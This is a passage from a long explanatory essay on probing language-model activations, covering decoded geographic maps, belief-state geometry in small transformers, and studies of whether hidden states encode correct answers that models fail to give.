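The strongest evidence for finer geography comes from another experiment, in which Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably missed this information because getting the country right reduced its squared error much more. After Barenholtz also removed what averaged static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. To me this suggests that Llama-2 has learned more about positions within countries than the ordinary decoded map shows, and that most of this information isn't in the static vectors, at least not in a form that a linear method can remove.

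The advantage also depends on the transformer's processing. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input embeddings over all the tokens in a name, the R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. The later layers must therefore do more than bring together the tokens in a name.

Every method failed when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always predicting the mean. With the Americas missing, its median error in longitude was 152°. This is a harsh test of a linear probe, because without the Americas very few of the training places lie far west of Greenwich, and the probe has to extrapolate well beyond its labels. It would probably fail even if the network contained a perfect globe, because longitude isn't a weighted sum of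 *x*, *y* and *z*. Repeating the test with the three-dimensional targets would be fairer. When Barenholtz left out whole periods to test predictions of years of death, the language models did better than the static vectors. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

For pain and emotion, Barenholtz again found that static word vectors carry much, but not all, of the information decoded from hidden activations. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a "pain direction" in 25 open models that separated descriptions of pain from control sentences with an AUC of 0.91–1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences, but they were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), which the directions in all 25 models could do. Sofroniew and colleagues had decoded characters' emotions from Claude Sonnet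 4.5, using stories whose writer wasn't allowed to name the emotion. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used others written under the same instructions. Static vectors recognised twelve emotions in these with an average AUC of 0.84–0.88. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention an arrest, a lost job and a broken marriage, and those words are enough for a decoder to identify the emotion.

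Static embeddings are a baseline for decoding only. They can't explain how a language model behaves or show whether it uses its information about location; testing for use takes an intervention. The largest transformer in Barenholtz's comparison was Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that is tiny by current standards, so larger ones may have much better order within countries. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy and success on held-out places can't settle whether language models have a model of the world.

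### Comparing it with the land-and-water map

The maps in *how does a blind model see the earth* plot a model's answers about what is at given coordinates, while Gurnee and Tegmark's map plots coordinates decoded from a model's activations for place names. In the land-and-water map, oceans are blue because the model answered "Water" there. In the decoded map, they are mostly empty because the dataset lists few places there, so the outline of Africa depends heavily on the dataset. Fitting the probe also required tens of thousands of correct coordinates, while the land-and-water map used none.

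A probe's typical errors are also different. When the activations contain little information about a place, the probe tends to put it near the average location in its training data, which pulls obscure places towards the middle of the map. A probe has no bias towards "Land" and can't lose a minus sign.

A decoded map may leave out much of what a model has learned, so it is an unreliable standard for grading the model's answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich could decode little about the positions of objects in the night sky from the activations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but when they asked the model for the coordinates, it placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions. It is a reasoning model, and they had recorded its activations without letting it reason, which may account for some of the gap. But the probe's errors were far larger than the model's, so grading the answers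 against the decoded map would have marked correct ones as wrong.

Grading the probe by the model's answers doesn't work either. Decoupes and Guille fitted probes on 100 French cities and tested them on 900 others, but the small base models gave no usable answers to compare with the probes' results. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made the small models' answers usable, but it made the decoded maps worse in the Llama family. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fine-tuning had erased some of the geography or only changed its format so that a linear probe could no longer read it.

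## Why can a hidden state hold more than the next output reveals?

The unembedding and the softmax compute the output from the final hidden activation alone, and they can give different activations the same output. Suppose an activation has two entries, the logits for YES and NO. The activations (3, 1) and (8, 6) both have a margin of 2, so the probability of YES is 0.88 in both cases and they have the same colour on an output map. A probe on the activations could still tell them apart.

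In information theory, the general rule is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For any property *Y*,

$$I(Y;\text{output}) \le I(Y;\text{hidden activation}) \le I(Y;\text{input})$$

Each step of the computation can lose information about *Y*, but no step can create any.

How much information is lost between the final hidden activation and the output depends on which outputs the researcher keeps. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the logarithms of the ratios between token probabilities are a linear transformation of the final hidden activation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and an estimated 4,600 entries in its activations, so there are far more probabilities than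 activation entries to recover. A researcher who saves all the probabilities loses almost nothing from the final activation, but saving only the margin between YES and NO reduces thousands of numbers to one, and saving only the winning word loses even more.

### The input already contains the answer

The right-hand side of the inequality is a problem for decoded maps. No hidden activation can contain more information about Brest's location than the name "Brest" does, just as no layer can add information to a photograph.

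Activations may also preserve all of the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost certainly produce different final activations at the last token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth functions inside the network. In practice, no two prompts had the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the next-token probabilities. In principle, a powerful enough decoder could therefore extract any property of the prompt from the activations, or even from the full set of those probabilities.

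In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that the activations of BERT, an early transformer from Google, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. We would therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They also trained the strongest probes they could in 11 languages, and BERT's activations beat static embeddings at identifying parts of speech in only five. They suggested that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they didn't define ease of extraction. *Conditional probing* (2021) replies similarly that a network is useful when it makes a label more accessible, even if it adds no information.

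Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition. First choose a family *V* of predictors that the decoder may use, such as all linear ones. Let *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors can achieve when it sees *X*, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Let *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) be the lowest average surprise without *X*. The usable information is the difference:

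$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If *V* contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of *Y*. The R² of a linear probe therefore measures how much information a linear predictor can use.

Computation can increase usable information. Take two random bits, *a* and *b*, and let *Y* be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (the XOR of the bits). The two bits determine *Y* completely, but a linear probe on them has an R² of 0, because knowing only one bit doesn't help predict *Y*. If a layer adds the product *ab* to the activation, the probe can compute *Y* as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, and its R² rises to 1. The layer has added no information, but it has computed the product, which a linear probe can't do.

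This also explains how a model's answers can be more accurate than a linear probe, as they were for the positions of stars. The later computation can make information much easier to read, although the answers can't contain information that was missing from everything the network computed.

### Three beliefs with the same prediction

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Zero-One-Random process, which is small enough to work through by hand. The process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, so it might produce 010011010. It has three states: S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit a random bit).

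An observer sees the bits but not the state of the process. The best the observer can do is to keep a probability for each state, which together make up the belief state. After seeing a token *x*, the observer updates the belief state η to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is a row of probabilities, and the entry of the matrix *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator and makes the new beliefs sum to 1. With the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the matrices are

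$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before any data, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the observer sees a 1. S0 can't emit a 1, S1's 1/3 moves to SR, and half of SR's 1/3 moves to S0. This gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the total of 1/2 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, S0's 1/3 moves to S1 and half of SR's 2/3 moves to S0. This gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by the total of 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

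If the observer sees 01 instead, the 0 changes the belief state to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Only S1 can then emit the 1, so the belief state becomes (0, 0, 1) and the observer knows that the next bit is random.

The next bit is always 0 from S0, never 0 from S1, and 0 half the time from SR. The probability of a 0 is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 with no data, and it is also 1/2 after the bits 10 or the bits 01. The three belief states are very different, but a plot of next-token probabilities puts them all at the same point.

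Looking two bits ahead separates them:

| Seen so far | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Next bit is 0 | Next two: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A researcher can recover some hidden distinctions without a probe by plotting the probabilities of longer continuations. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. It recovered 24% of the prompts exactly from the probabilities at one step of Llama's reply, and a version that used 64 steps recovered 51%.

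However, longer outputs don't show where the network stored the distinction. To fill in the table's last row for a real network, a researcher would give it 010 and 011 and read the next prediction each time. At that later position, attention can look back at the original 01, so the network may have worked out only then that the second bit must be 0. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about training. Because attention can look up earlier tokens, a transformer can learn to predict the next token well without compressing everything it needs into the final activation at each position. Decoding the activation after 01 tests more directly whether the network stored the distinction there.

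### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues ran that kind of test on two other processes. They trained small transformers, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on next-token prediction alone. They then calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to predict those states from the activations.

The first process, Mess3, has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each state favours one token and tends to persist. With the paper's matrices, seeing an A moves the belief state from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B then moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The probe recovered this fractal from the final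 layer.

Since the researchers supplied the fractal as labels, the probe might have imposed it on the data. To check, they shuffled the points among the inputs. The probe then put every input near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the probe on 20% of the data and still recovered the fractal from the other 80%. These controls are good evidence that the activations, and not just the labels, contain the pattern.

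But Mess3 doesn't show that the activations hold more than the next output reveals. The published matrices imply that the probability of the next token being A is about 0.11 + 0.66 × the belief in the first state, and the same formula links the other two tokens to the other two states. A plot of a perfect predictor's next-token probabilities would therefore show the same fractal at about two-thirds the size.

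The second process, RRXOR, was designed to break this link. It emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. After decoding the belief states, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of them in the decoded map. The true distances between belief states predicted these distances much better (R² = 0.95) than the distances between next-token probabilities did (R² = 0.31).

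The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce them. But if the activations had contained only the next-token probabilities, the probe would have mapped belief states with the same prediction to the same point. It didn't, so the activations must also have contained information that distinguished these states.

A network has a reason to keep more in its hidden state than the next output reveals, because two contexts with the same prediction for the next bit can require different predictions later, and training penalises errors at the later positions too. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the same idea to define what an ideal predictor has to distinguish, counting two histories as the same state only if they give the same probabilities for all future tokens. In both of Shai and colleagues'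 experiments, the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. The inputs contained the belief states from the start, so the drop in error suggests that training made them easier to read.

### Which layer should a researcher decode?

For RRXOR, the probe recovered the belief states only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one long list. The final layer alone gave a poor reconstruction.

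The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising. After the last layer, only the unembedding reads the residual stream, and it uses it only to predict the next token. Attention blocks at later positions take information from earlier points in the stream. A distinction that matters only for later tokens therefore has to be present at an earlier point, but the network can drop it by the end of the last layer. Different layers can also hold different parts of the belief state. Shai and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which predictions about distant tokens were best read from intermediate layers.

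Activations can form different patterns even at two points within the same layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 and plotted its activations before and after the feed-forward block. The final activations matched the fractal of belief states, but the earlier ones formed a different fractal. The correct update for a token depends on the belief just before it, so an observer has to process the tokens in order. Attention processes them in parallel, adding a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant ones. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the earlier fractal from the restriction that parallel processing imposes. The feed-forward block then turned this fractal into something close to the correct belief states.

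A researcher who looks only at the last layer could therefore conclude that a network lacks information it has just finished using. It is better to report the probe's score at every layer and for all the layers combined. Combining layers gives the probe several times as many inputs, which makes it easier to fit accidental patterns, so the shuffled control is especially useful there. Even failure at every layer wouldn't show that the network lacks the information. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly, although a linear probe can't recover the belief states from it.

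### Larger models and more natural text

The original experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. A belief state for ordinary text would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found one way a network can save space. They combined five independent processes, with three dimensions each, into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. In these processes, as in Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so the experiment shows how the network arranges beliefs but doesn't test whether it holds information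 that those probabilities lack.

The clearest result from a pretrained language model is also visible in its full output. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution. The activations formed smooth curves as the mean or the spread changed, and the output probabilities had a similar shape. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean but stayed too spread out for about 300 numbers. A plot of the full output shows this temporary uncertainty without any decoding, but a plot of only the most likely number would miss most of it.

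For ordinary text, nobody knows the correct belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) therefore searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few states would. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. According to the paper's text, none of the three control groups passed this test, but according to a table caption, one did. Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson changed the activations, and it scored 0.42 compared with 0.36 for a control group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the test again concerns only the next token.

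*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addresses the missing labels by adding a hidden variable to the text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone and compared it with an ideal observer that was given the ring and the effect of each direction on every word.

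A linear probe on the best layer of the new model predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Its top guess for the active direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction in the recent text, and knowledge of the ring adds about 0.08. The two models scored the same before the first switch in a document, when knowing the ring can't help.

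Each token gave only 0.05–0.1 nats of evidence about the direction, or at most about a seventh of a bit. The variable affects the next-token probabilities, but so do many other things, so an output map would probably show little sign of it. The probe could find it because the model had accumulated the evidence over many tokens and because Jerpelea knew what to look for.

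## Can a model encode an answer it does not give?

A model's hidden activations may favour the correct answer to a factual question even though the model almost always gives a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and propose a way to measure it. In one example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76.

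### Ranking the possible answers

Their measure, K, needs a scoring function, which is any rule that uses the model to give each possible answer a number. For one question, the researchers pair every correct answer with every wrong one. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, much like an AUC computed within a single question.

An external scoring function uses only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer (the product of its tokens' probabilities), the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability of the reply that meant "correct". An internal scoring function can also use hidden activations. Theirs was a linear probe on the activations for the question and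 answer together. These are some of the scores for the Volvo question:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
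| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But K measures only the order, and the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected every answer.

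The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a work. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. Training on the model's ordinary right and wrong answers might have taught the probe to recognise hard questions instead of correct answers.

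The probe had a higher average K than any external function in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, and Llama's gap was small because P(True) did much better there than the other two external functions. Llama could often verify an answer that it was unlikely to generate, so asking it whether an answer is correct reveals much of what its ordinary answers leave out.

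In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. A learned preference for likely answers can't explain this, because it would have ranked these answers lower. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

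### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much of such a gap requires hidden activations. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each problem's conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a reversed negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Changing the order of the options made no difference.

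The problems used 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 topics. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the hidden activations from 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe's AUC on the held-out structures was 0.964.

Part of this score comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds on its own, since a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the model's input. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in different roles, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. The activations therefore contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

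The margin between YES and NO, which can be measured without a probe, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. But the model answered YES every time, because every margin was above zero, the threshold at which the answer changes to NO. The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above that threshold.

Six invented margins show how this works:

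| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin − 2.5 | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 3.6 | YES | 1.1 | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.2 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| C | Yes | 2.7 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| D | No | 2.9 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| E | No | 2.3 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| F | No | 1.8 | YES | −0.7 | NO |

The mean margin is 2.75, about 4.7 standard deviations above zero. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs (all except C and D), so AUC is 0.89, but accuracy is 50%. Subtracting 2.5 from every margin raises accuracy to 5/6, or 83%, without changing the AUC.

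Villuri and colleagues call the underlying problem the readout bottleneck. If a model has to choose between two words, its answer depends on one number:

$$m = u \cdot h$$

Here *h* is the final hidden activation, and *u* is the unembedding's row for YES minus its row for NO. The answer is YES if *m* is positive. Information about validity can be lost in either step, from *h* to *m* or from *m* to the answer. For the answer to be right, valid and invalid conclusions have to differ along *u*, and zero has to fall between them. In Qwen3-0.6B, *u* separated the two groups 75% as well as the probe's direction did, and the position of zero was the larger problem.

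#### Moving the threshold

To repair the answers, the researchers fitted a single offset on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). The examples therefore seem to have worked mainly by shifting the margins relative to the threshold rather than by teaching the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve with the original margins, so the reasoning probably added useful computation.

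The offset also varied with the wording of the question. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), but the AUC of the margin varied much less. The base version of the same small model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so training on human preferences, which might make a model too agreeable, didn't create the problem.

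### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, two AUCs can suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold, directly or with a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only methods that use hidden activations |
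| Absent | Low | About as low | Neither, because there is no verdict for the probe to recover |

By this standard, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. Only the probe's extra 0.076 of AUC would require access to the model's internals.

The researchers also built a task on which a probe couldn't succeed by detecting plausibility. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

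Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the audit found essentially nothing. This is a useful check because it shows that the method doesn't indicate hidden knowledge wherever researchers look for it. "Absent" still means only that a linear probe found no verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. This was the closest any of these tests came to showing concealment, though the probe was not very accurate.

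One result doesn't fit any of the diagnoses. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, for example "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the AUC of its margin fell as low as 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Moving the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, but the information is still in the output, and swapping the meanings of the letters would recover it.

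### How much needs internal access?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their evidence is strong on the logic problems but applies less well to the facts in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how answers are ranked, so a bad threshold can't explain the probe's higher K. P(True) is also already a kind of margin, because Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the logits of two replies. The probe beat P(True) by 57% for Gemma, a much larger advantage than it had over the margin on the logic problems.

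That comparison may still overstate how much knowledge is hidden. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas P(True) had no training and used only one wording. Its prompt also required the model to reply with the letter A or B, and Villuri and colleagues found that margins between arbitrary letters can be unreliable. A common name like "BMW" might also have a high generation probability whatever the question, and none of the external functions corrected for this. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external function, so beating three is good evidence, but a better function could still match the probe.

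Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, present evidence that a model's hidden states can encode a correct answer the model does not give. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and found that the two used different directions in the residual stream. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct option 58.8% of the time, while the correctness probe identified it 80.1% of the time. On several tests of general knowledge, the probe was no better than the model. Changing the hidden activations so that the model's choice followed the correctness probe raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%.

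These results show that using hidden activations can improve the answers, but they don't rule out that a simpler method would too. Park and colleagues mainly compared their method with two others that also use internal layers. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct option is "undetermined" about half of the time, but Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time. A constant bias against that option would produce the same pattern, and adding a fixed amount to its logit would test this. On TruthfulQA, the probe might also have learned from its labelled examples what correct answers in that test tend to look like. The probes' limited transfer between datasets fits this explanation, although different tasks may instead use different directions.

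Other prompts can also recover facts without a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this definition, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but they couldn't recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but couldn't be recalled directly. The gap partly reflects the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, but all four ordinary questions to count as knowing it. The researchers suggest that a better prompt may sometimes recover knowledge that seems to require a probe.

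Reasoning can help a model produce an answer that was not ready beforehand. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated many times. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so the extra computation alone helped. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without being easy to decode from the activations at the end of the question.

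### When the model writes its own answer

Many probing studies let the model write freely, then train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that these probes work best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe's AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

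They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30–40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. This is their main evidence that a model can encode a correct answer while usually giving a wrong one. But probes trained on one dataset rarely did better than output probabilities when tested on another. The probes also detected questions that drew many different answers (AUC 0.84–0.90) much better than questions on which the model kept repeating the same mistake (0.59–0.67). A probe that mostly detected uncertainty would show the same pattern.

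Villuri and colleagues found an even simpler explanation for some high scores. They asked models to write the conclusion of a logic problem, and the models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see were wrong without looking inside the model. The researchers compared probes with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels based on keywords, the features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two language models judged the answers more carefully, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the hidden activations to the features brought no improvement.

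Poor labels can create a signal too. If a grader marks an answer as correct because it shares words with a reference answer, then anything that tracks length or wording will appear to predict correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that one detector based on hidden activations had an AUC of 0.873 for Mistral with word-overlap labels, but 0.669 when a language model graded the answers by meaning. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some much more elaborate detectors.

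Length doesn't always explain a probe's performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) looked for unsupported statements in generated text. Length alone had an AUC of 0.664, while the probe had 0.894, and still 0.881 among answers of similar length. But the probe used activations from a different model reading the finished text, so even a probe that easily outperforms length may provide no evidence of what the model that wrote the text encoded.

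*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared pairs of attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Using the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, a probe gave the eventually correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. On a second set of questions, a language model fine-tuned on the same visible text did about as well in such comparisons, so much of the signal was probably in the words.

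Probes may add more when they predict the model's own decision than when they predict whether its answer is correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, and 9.6 points when the questions were about events after its training. The model has to compute whether to refuse, but it doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct.

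### Do larger models hide less?

On the logic problems, the probe's advantage over the margin in AUC shrank from 0.076 for the smallest Qwen3 to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. This is weak evidence that larger models have less hidden knowledge, because the task was too easy for them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the margin's AUC was already 0.979, so a probe could add at most 0.021. The probe also gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 problems that this model got wrong, so a small difference in AUC can still matter for the remaining errors. A harder task would better test whether the gap closes.

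Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found in *LUMOS* that the gap narrows with model size, this time for facts. They used OLMo 2 models with 7–32 billion parameters, whose training text is public, so they could check which facts the models had seen. For rare facts, a linear probe scored 84%, while the model expressed 54%. These percentages come from different kinds of test, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of facts that is hidden.

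The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 84.8% when it could write freely, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its margins with a fitted threshold gave 94.2%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models still have an extreme preference for yes and others for no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no reply combines the model's verdict, its preference for one word, and its preference for whichever option comes first.

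Gekhman and colleagues limited *Inside-Out* to models with 7–9 billion parameters because generating and grading 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute. Villuri and colleagues tested models of no more than 8 billion parameters, using only short English logic problems and grid paths. Outside researchers can't read the activations of the largest commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues could test only behaviour. A company with access could compare a probe with P(True), in several wordings, on facts that its model fails to recall. This would show how much of the remaining gap can be detected only with internal access.

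## Does the network use what a decoder finds?

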